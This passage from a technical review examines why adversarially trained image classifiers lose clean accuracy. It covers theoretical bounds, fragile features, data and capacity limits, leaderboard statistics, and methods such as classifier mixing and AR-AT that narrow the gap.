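Now suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.6. If y is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.6, and the mean of their average falls from 0.3 to −0.3. The average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of x₁, because lowering it from 1 to 0.4 leaves it positive. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is 4.87 points lower than that of the average.

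A cleverer classifier can't escape the conflict. Consider inputs with x₁ = +1 and weak features that average about −0.3. Some are positive examples that an attacker has altered. Others are unaltered negative examples whose x₁ happens to be wrong. The two kinds look exactly alike, so the classifier has to give them the same answer. Answering "positive" is right for the attacked examples, which make up 95% of attacked positives, and wrong for the unaltered ones, which make up 5% of negatives. Each point of clean accuracy gained by answering "negative" can therefore lose 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general rule: if x₁ is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

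δ·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

More data would not help, because the proof covers even a classifier built with full knowledge of the probabilities. A smaller budget would help: at ε = 0.1, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time under attack, which is better than x₁. Its accuracy falls to 84% at ε = 0.2 and 50% at ε = 0.3. The budget needed to reverse the average shrinks as the number of weak features grows. With 10,000 of them, a mean of only 0.03·y gives the same 99.87% accuracy without an attack, and ε = 0.06 is enough to reverse it.

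### Fragile features in real images

Real networks do rely on patterns like these weak features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any quantity that a model can compute from an image, such as how furry the animal looks. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over images x with labels y, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is fragile if the worst permitted change to each image destroys or reverses that agreement.

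To test whether fragile features alone can teach a network anything, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took an image, say of a dog, and altered it slightly until a standard network called it a cat. They then put it in the new training set with the label "cat". A person still sees a dog, and only the small alteration connects the image with its new label. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones:

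| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet uses only some of ImageNet's classes. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats on the test and score badly. The network in that row still got 43.7% right, against 10% for guessing. With random labels, visible features might have contributed a little, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

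They also ran the reverse experiment, building images that kept mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. Standard training on these images, without adversarial examples, produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. As they let the classifier use pixels less and less correlated with the label, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

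Together these experiments are strong evidence that standard networks gain accuracy from fragile features, but they don't prove that accurate classification requires such features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem where standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists and adversarial training finds it.

### How the necessary loss grows with the budget

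When the classes follow known normal distributions, the unavoidable loss can be calculated exactly. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the formula. Suppose one class has mean μ, the other has mean −μ, and both have the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary separately and together. Without an attack, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ. Against an ℓ2 attacker with budget b, they are

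(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ solves τ·‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = b. If the features are uncorrelated, feature i gets the weight μᵢ/(σᵢ² + τ), where σᵢ is its standard deviation. The best robust classifier thus treats every feature as if it had extra noise with variance τ.

Suppose feature A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while feature B has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. B predicts better because its mean is three standard deviations from zero, but a small change can reverse its sign.

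| Budget b | Weight of B relative to A | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 99.92% | – |
| 0.05 | 25 | 99.92% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 88.8% | 72.5% |

Robustness lowers clean accuracy by about a thousandth of a percentage point at a budget of 0.05 and by 11 points at 0.5. No amount of data could recover those 11 points, because the formula already assumes full knowledge of both classes. The standard weights are still worse for anyone who expects attacks, since their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is only 5.7%.

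Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a bound that doesn't require normal distributions. They compare two ways of dividing up the input space between two classes. One is the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable class and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. The other has the highest possible robust accuracy at budget ε. Either may use regions of any shape, which represents the richest possible class of models. The distance between the two classifiers' regions is at most

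- a constant times √ε, if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners;
- a constant times ε, if that boundary is smooth.

A robust classifier loses clean accuracy when it rounds off corners in the decision boundary. Cutting a corner back by a distance r reduces exposure to attack in proportion to ε·r, but increases the number of misclassified inputs in proportion to r³. These effects balance when r is about √ε.

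Both bounds concern the position of the boundary, not clean accuracy. Moving the boundary by a small distance h adds an error of only order h², because the two classes are almost equally probable near the boundary and mistakes there add little to the total error. Under the same assumptions, the necessary loss of clean accuracy is therefore at most of order ε² for a smooth boundary and ε for one with corners. This matches the example with features A and B, where the boundary is smooth and the loss is tiny at first but grows quickly later.

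The proof assumes that the class probabilities vary continuously and that one class's advantage grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. It doesn't establish how large the constant is for a real dataset, only that it typically grows with the number of features. The bound is therefore informative about very small budgets, but nobody knows whether 8/255 is very small for CIFAR-10.

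The trade-off proved by Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a result about linear classifiers, which would mean that richer models could easily avoid it. The two papers' results are still compatible, because the Tsipras problem has neither continuous probabilities nor a budget close to zero. Its x₁ takes only two values, and its budget of 0.6 is twice the weak features' mean of 0.3.

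### Are photographs separated widely enough?

A trade-off of the Tsipras kind requires an attacker who can make one class look like another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured whether the usual budgets allow this. For each image, they found the nearest image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance:

| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
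|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |

Apart from a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, images from different classes are more than 2ε apart in every dataset. An attacker who can move each image by at most ε therefore can't make two of them meet.

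If any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate on clean images and on images an attacker has moved by less than r. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that picks the class containing the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves a dog picture by less than r, it is still less than r from a dog image and more than r from every image of another class, so the answer stays "dog".

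This result doesn't contradict the Tsipras theorem, because the two assume different data. The classes in the Tsipras problem overlap because normal distributions have no outer limit. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic, but the distances they measured between images can't establish this. The ℓ∞ distance between two images depends only on the pixel that differs most, and among thousands of pixels at least one usually differs a lot.

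A sample from the Tsipras problem would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that problem is both accurate and robust. With 100 weak features and ε = 0.6, the probability that a given positive and a given negative example lie within 2ε of each other is less than 1 in 10²⁴, so fifty thousand examples would almost certainly look well separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds for all images only if the available ones are representative.

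Human vision offers a better argument that robustness and accuracy are compatible. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* points out that researchers choose perturbation budgets small enough for people not to notice the change, so the attack doesn't alter how people classify the images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. On this view, human performance shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not that it can gain the last few points that a standard network achieves.

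### Too few training examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, there may be too little training data to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* proves that robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, whatever the training method. The proof uses two normally distributed classes with d features. In a setting where one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

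In a case with 10,000 features, each feature has a fixed mean of +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. A learner with only one training example uses it as the weights. On a new example from the same class, the noise mostly cancels out. The score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the classifier is almost always right.

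An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise in the weights makes that sum larger. Here the sum is about 25,000, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker lowers the score by about 12,600, and the classifier fails. If the learner averages nine examples instead, the standard deviation of the noise in each weight falls to 1 and the sum falls to about 11,700. The attack then lowers the score by only 5,800, and the classifier withstands it.

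This explains why robust accuracy needs more data, but not why clean accuracy falls, since the average of nine examples is at least as good on unaltered inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* shows that adding correctly labelled examples can make predictions on unaltered inputs worse, even in linear regression without noise, where the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust.

Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁, and that x₁ and x₂ were both zero in all the training data so far. Of all the weights that fit the data, training picks the smallest, so both weights are 0. Now add an example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the correct answer, y = 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has improved, but the second was right and is now wrong. If the two features are uncorrelated and their squares average 1 and 9 on ordinary inputs, the mean squared error rises from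 1 to

0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5.

Another example that distinguished x₁ from x₂ would reduce the error to zero. In adversarial training, the altered copies of the training images correspond to this added example. They force the model to fit local detail, and when there is too little data, the model fits the overall pattern less well.

If this explanation is right, the loss should shrink as the training set grows, but the evidence conflicts. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* reports that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed with more data. Tsipras and colleagues, whose experiments included CIFAR-10, report that adversarial training helped clean accuracy or did little harm with few examples (the benefit was clearest on MNIST), but fell behind standard training with more.

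Both findings could be parts of one curve. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* cites concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who analysed a simpler problem mathematically. Against a weak attacker, the gap first grew with more data, then shrank and disappeared. Against an attacker strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap remained even with unlimited data. Nobody has shown that the gap on CIFAR-10 would disappear with enough data, as it did against the weak attacker.

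Adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard model, as described earlier, raised the clean accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy against a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. This is good evidence that limited data causes part of the loss in clean accuracy. However, the same images also raised the clean accuracy of standard training, from 95.2% to 96.4%. The gap between standard and PGD training therefore shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6, so more than half of it remained.

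### A different definition of robustness

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off to the usual objective for robust models, which requires the same answer everywhere within the budget. But the correct probabilities may change from one point to the next. For example, a blurred photograph might have a 90% probability of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version only 60%. The usual objective penalises a model that reports both figures correctly, because its answer has changed. The paper's alternative, SCORE, compares the model's probabilities for the altered image with the correct ones for that image. A model that has learned the true probabilities is then both accurate and robust by definition.

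SCORE helps where the usual objective makes a model too smooth, but not where an attacker changes the input without changing its true label. In the Tsipras problem, most inputs that look like a positive example with reversed weak features are negative, so "negative" is an acceptable answer under SCORE. A bank can't use that standard, because overstating income doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay a loan. Even with the new definition, too small a training set can cause a trade-off in practice, according to the paper.

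Training a network to give the same answer after an image is changed need not reduce clean accuracy if the change really is irrelevant. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs that an attacker could rotate by up to 30 degrees and shift by about a tenth of their width. Training on the worst of ten such changes raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

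### Network size and shared neurons

Small models may be unable to fit the more complicated decision boundary that robustness requires. Morris and colleagues cite Nakkiran's result on a problem where linear classifiers can't achieve both low clean error and low robust error, which Nakkiran attributes to the classifiers' simplicity. Yang and colleagues found a mild version of this on MNIST when they trained two networks with TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, at a high setting of β. The smaller network had 97.54% clean accuracy, 1.7 points less than with standard training. The larger one had 99.59%, slightly more than with standard training.

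A network may use its capacity for superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap a little. This works because most features are absent from most images, so the overlaps rarely add up. An attacker can make them add up by slightly raising many features at once. If a feature's pattern overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 others, raising each of the 50 by 0.2 produces a false signal of 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as strong as if the feature were present.

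Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. In the examples they examined, the average overlap was about twice as large in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

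If robustness requires less overlap between features, a network of a given size can represent fewer of them and so loses clean accuracy. Larger networks should then lose less, which fits the MNIST result. But the link between fewer features and lower accuracy is an inference, since Gorton and Lewis did not measure how much the lost features contributed to accuracy.

The evidence from real networks is also less direct. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in adversarially trained and standard versions of ResNet-18. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent each classifier's activity as a combination of a few features. This worked better for the more robust versions, which suggests that they have less superposition. But the reduced superposition could be a result of robustness rather than its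 cause. Adversarial training may first teach a network to ignore fragile features, leaving it with fewer features to store and therefore less overlap between them.

### Examples near the boundary

Another diagnosis comes from Wang and Liu (2025), who argue in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that the network overlearns the training images on which adversarial training keeps failing. Many researchers have assumed that the network learns these hard examples too little, and have given them more weight or adjusted their perturbation budgets.

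In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and then attacked with 20-step PGD. The attack moved the class scores less on the images where it succeeded than on those where it failed. It succeeded on images that were close to the decision boundary, not because their scores were especially unstable. In a standard network tested with random noise, the scores moved most on the images where the noise changed the prediction, as one would expect.

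Wang and Liu attribute the loss of clean accuracy to adversarial training pushing the network to give an image and its altered copy the same scores. Once the scores match, they contain no information about the direction of the attack, so training can't use that direction to move the decision boundary further away. The boundary ends up unevenly placed and more complicated, and the network does worse on new images. Their remedy is to train the network so that its scores change in proportion to the input. Halfway from the original to the altered image, the scores should have made half of their total change. In their tests on three image datasets, this improved both clean and robust accuracy.

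The measurement alone does not show that small movements cause the network to fail on these images, because they might only be a sign that the images are hard. An image close to the boundary needs only a small movement to cross it, and the network may give such images weak scores, which have less room to move. The success of the remedy is better evidence, although a penalty that makes scores change smoothly could also help for other reasons.

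The diagnosis is compatible with Lee and Chung's explanation of robust overfitting, in which a network memorises noise in the hardest images. In both accounts, putting more emphasis on the hardest images during training makes the result worse. The diagnosis conflicts with methods that give those images extra weight on the assumption that the network hasn't learned them well enough.

### Telling the causes apart

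An engineer who sees clean accuracy fall can start by comparing training images with new ones. Yang and colleagues report both figures for clean images:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 100.00% | 93.81% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 99.84% | 83.51% |
| MNIST, smaller network, standard | 100.00% | 99.20% |
| MNIST, smaller network, TRADES | 97.50% | 97.54% |

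The smaller MNIST network makes errors equally often on training images and new ones. It is too small to fit both the robust objective and the labels, and a larger network fixed the problem. The CIFAR-10 network has ample capacity, since it classifies almost every clean training image correctly, but its accuracy falls on new images, so a larger network is not the obvious remedy.

High accuracy on the training images does not rule out an unavoidable loss, because a large enough network could memorise a sample from the Tsipras problem, including attacked copies, and still face the same trade-off on new examples. Changing the training method while keeping the data fixed is more informative. Yang and colleagues did this by adding dropout to TRADES (with β = 3) on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and accuracy against ten-step PGD rose from 54.37% to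 62.41%. The best standard network had a clean accuracy of 96.66%, so dropout recovered almost half of the loss without new data or a weaker defence. On CIFAR-10 the gain in clean accuracy was under one point. Adding dropout to the standard CIFAR-10 network, without adversarial training, left its accuracy under attack at 0%.

No comparable experiment can show that the remaining loss is unavoidable, because a new dataset or training method might reduce it. A proof requires the true probabilities of each class, which researchers have for artificial problems but not for photographs. The theory is also of little use at realistic sample sizes. Morris and colleagues extend their bound to finite training sets, but it requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d). For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072 pixel values and ε = 0.031, that number has nearly 7,000 digits.

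## How large is the accuracy cost for image classifiers, and what reduces it?

On average, published robust image classifiers score between about 4 and 17 percentage points lower on ordinary images than standard models of the same or similar architecture. The loss depends heavily on the dataset and the perturbation budget. Training on more images has reduced the loss the most. Mixing a robust model with a standard one recovers a few more points but slightly lowers robustness.

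### The gap across 186 models

Bunzel calculated the loss of clean accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. The last two columns give the mean loss in percentage points:

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against same or similar architecture | Loss against best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
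| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

On CIFAR-10, models hardened against ℓ∞ attacks misclassify an average of 12.5% of ordinary images, about two and a half times as many as standard models of similar design. In the same test, the loss in accuracy compared with a standard model of similar architecture ranges from 0.11 to 15.76 percentage points. Of the 184 models for which such a comparison is available, only a few are more accurate than the standard model, and none by more than 0.4 points.

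The best standard models reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Robust models compare less well with these than with typical standard models, because many of the best standard models use newer architectures, and some were trained on huge outside collections, such as Google's 300 million labelled images. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy loss is 17.88 points when measured against the best standard model and 9.48 points against the median one, which reaches 82.60%.

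Bunzel also tried excluding standard models trained on extra data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.00%. That score belongs to CoCa, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned images, so the filter appears not to have excluded it. Comparing each robust model only with standard models from the same year or earlier also changes little, because the standard records were set in 2022 or earlier.

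The ten most robust models in each test lose less accuracy than the average model. Compared with the best standard model, they lose a mean of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 5.70 under ℓ2, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related network instead. For WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, Bunzel used WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, also far smaller than WideResNet-70-16, has 96.0% in the same comparison. With standard training, WideResNet-70-16 would probably reach at least 96.0%, so the substitution probably understates how much accuracy the defence loses.

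When only exact matches are kept, the mean accuracy loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 4.0 under ℓ2. On ImageNet it stays at 8.5 points, because Bunzel counts every match there as exact. On CIFAR-100 it falls from 17.5 points to 14.0, but only ten models remain.

The higher CIFAR-100 figure probably contains a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute. The substitute would then have 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is exactly its accuracy on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the robust model's loss 5.6 points.

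The largest loss in the CIFAR-100 comparison, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same wrong baseline. The model tables of Croce and colleagues include another WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy, which would show this loss against a baseline of 95.34%. The tables list nine CIFAR-100 models built on this network. With a baseline of 80.75% for all nine, the mean loss would be about 14 points, the same as for the exact matches.

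The baselines also come from different training recipes. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, whereas the model that Croce and colleagues distribute reaches 94.78%. This 1.2-point difference is about a sixth of the mean loss. For ImageNet, Bunzel took many baselines from an older recipe although an improved one was available, which makes the loss look smaller. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ test used extra training data, which also hides part of the accuracy lost to the defence.

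The comparison includes no models newer than 2024, and its averages weight old and recent models equally. On ImageNet, mean clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for 2019 models to 77.35% for 2024 models, so the overall mean of 73.12% understates the clean accuracy of models available now.

Some of the study's figure captions contradict its tables, which are more reliable. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the ten most robust models average 93.65%.

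### The best scores so far

Bunzel's most robust models all use MeanSparse, an operation that its developers add to a finished, adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. With it, a CIFAR-10 model reached 93.60% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, and an ImageNet model reached 78.80% and 62.12%. Those robust figures come from AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and on that measure MeanSparse comes second or third:

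| Test | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, strongest known attack | Leader, clean accuracy | Leader, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 75.28% | 73.10% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 44.78% | 42.25% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.12% | 58.92% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

According to RobustBench, the stronger attack on CIFAR-10 was a version of PGD that replaced the MeanSparse operation with a smooth approximation, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used against masked gradients. MeanSparse had been added to the network that now leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, which has 73.71% robust accuracy without it. The stronger attack eliminated the apparent gain of 1.6 points. RobustBench records a similar result on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the stronger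 attack reduced it to 42.25%.

RobustBench's model tables contain nothing newer than 2024, and at least one later model has better scores. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. It reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 97.00% and 86.06% under ℓ2, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, all higher than the figures for the leaderboard's top models.

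The transformer's CIFAR-10 accuracy is only 3.7 points below the best standard model's. Its robust scores come from AutoAttack alone, as MeanSparse's did at first. They are less likely to fall as far as MeanSparse's did, because the transformer is a conventional adversarially trained network with no added operation that could mask its gradients.

### Losses in individual classes

Bunzel and RobustBench report only averages over all classes, which can hide a severe loss in a few classes. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a mean loss of 7.6 points could be 7.6 points in every class, or 38 points in two classes and none in the other eight.

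Accuracy probably falls more for some classes than others, because keeping the whole region around an image on the right side of the decision boundary is harder for classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, than for classes that look different, such as ships and frogs.

Failures under attack concentrate on particular images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four different methods and attacked each version with ten-step PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four versions resisted the attack or all four failed. The four versions also tended to confuse the same classes with each other. These results cover attacked images, not clean ones, but they suggest that switching to another form of adversarial training may not fix poor accuracy on a particular class.

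An engineer can check whether hardening reduces accuracy more for some classes than others by subtracting, for each class, the hardened model's clean accuracy from the standard model's. The test needs no attack or new training.

### More photographs and generated images

Extra training images have raised both clean and robust accuracy by large amounts. Croce and colleagues list several models with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture but different training images:

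| Training images | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| Extra photographs added (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| Generated images added (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The first two rows come from the same researchers and are the fairest comparison. The third also benefits from later improvements in training. The quality of the image generator seems to matter as well as the number of images. A WideResNet-70-16 trained in 2021 with 100 million images from an older generator reached 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, clearly below the 2023 result.

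Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the rest of the training the same. They used TRADES to train a medium-sized vision transformer for CIFAR-10, with a pool of 50 million generated images, and tested it with 40-step PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
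| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The transformer overfits badly on the 50,000 original photographs. Replacing a fifth of them with generated images raises clean accuracy by 14 points and robust accuracy by 10. Training on generated images alone works almost as well, although the original photographs still contribute indirectly if the generator was trained on them.

With this much data, the weight β in TRADES has little effect on robustness. In Wu and colleagues' tests, lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.39% to 95.21%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 70.98% to 71.22%. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier ResNet-18 experiments, however, lowering β always reduced robust accuracy. Engineers who add generated images should therefore retune β rather than reuse a value from a smaller dataset.

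The remaining improvement came from using a larger model and training it for longer. The medium transformer had 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. A larger one, trained for 10,000 epochs, reached the 95.76% and 74.97% given above. Few organisations will want to use that much computing to train a classifier with ten classes.

Standard models also improve with more images, so the accuracy cost shrinks by less than these gains, as it did with the 500,000 extra CIFAR-10 images described earlier.

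### Mixing a robust classifier with a standard one

An engineer can always raise clean accuracy by weakening the defence. When Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 3 to 1, for example, their network gained 3.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 5.0 points of robust accuracy. A method that only trades one kind of accuracy for the other is useful if it offers a better trade-off than changing β does.

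Mixing two classifiers does. The system runs a robust model and a standard model on the same image and takes a weighted average of their probabilities:

p(x) = α · p_robust(x) + (1 − α) · p_standard(x).

Suppose the robust model's weight in the mixture, α, is 0.6, and an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the standard model gives "dog" 100%. If the robust model gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% and "dog" 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 46%, so its answer is right. If the robust model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the mixture gives "cat" 42% and "dog" 52%, so its answer is wrong. When the standard model is certain of a wrong label, the mixture can be right only if the robust model's probability for the right label exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than (1 − α)/α, which is about 67 percentage points here.

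On an unaltered photograph, the standard model can correct the robust one. If the robust model wrongly gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%, and the standard model gives "cat" 99%, the mixture gives "cat" 64%. Mixing therefore works best when the robust model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, increases this difference in confidence by passing the robust model's scores through a nonlinear function before mixing, without retraining either network.

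Croce and colleagues list MixedNUTS models for three datasets. The table compares each with a leading single model that has the same architecture as the mixture's robust half, though it may not be the identical network:

| Dataset | Single robust model, clean | Single robust model, robust | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
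| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

MixedNUTS gains 2 to 8 points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, a much better trade than lowering β. The gain is largest on CIFAR-100, where the robust model makes the most mistakes for the other model to correct. An earlier mixing method traded away more robust accuracy for clean accuracy, reaching 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

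The system has to run two large networks for every image, which on CIFAR-10 are a ResNet-152 and the WideResNet-70-16. Someone able to train a new model may do better with a single one, since Wu and colleagues' transformer has higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the mixture. Mixing makes most sense for someone who already has one good model of each kind.

### Conflicting gradients and one-sided penalties

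TRADES penalises the difference between a model's predictions for an image and for its altered copy. A related penalty compares the network's internal representations of the two images. Training can bring these closer by moving the altered copy's representation towards the original's, which removes the effect of the attack. It can also move the original's representation towards the altered copy's, which makes the network treat ordinary images as if someone had attacked them.

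Waseda and colleagues found that moving z towards z′ works against correct classification. Two training goals conflict when their gradients point in opposing directions, so that a step towards one is a step away from the other. With the ordinary penalty, more than 40% of the network's weights had conflicting gradients. To prevent this, Waseda and colleagues treated z as a constant in the penalty, so that only z′ moves.

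Removing the conflict was not enough on its own. They tested each change with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Penalty and changes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| One-sided penalty | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Two-sided penalty, separate batch normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| One-sided penalty, separate batch normalisation | 85.51% | 49.30% |
| The same, with a predictor | 87.23% | 49.30% |

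Clean and altered images produce different means and spreads inside the network, so batch normalisation values averaged over both suit neither. Waseda and colleagues therefore kept separate values for the two kinds of image during training. They also added a small network, called a predictor, that estimates the clean image's internal representation (z) from the altered image's (z′), which makes training more stable.

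At test time, the model applies the batch normalisation trained on adversarial images to every input. Switching to the batch normalisation trained on clean images, with all other weights unchanged, raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% but reduced accuracy against 20-step PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%.

The complete method, AR-AT, reached 87.82% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy, compared with 83.77% and 42.42% for ordinary PGD training. A standard ResNet-18 had 94.17% clean accuracy in the group's earlier comparison, so AR-AT reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 10.4 points to 6.4.

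The gain in robustness is probably smaller than it looks, because the PGD baseline is weak. Other researchers have trained the same network with PGD to 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES is a more demanding comparison, and in the same tests AR-AT beats it by 6.6 points on clean images and half a point under attack.

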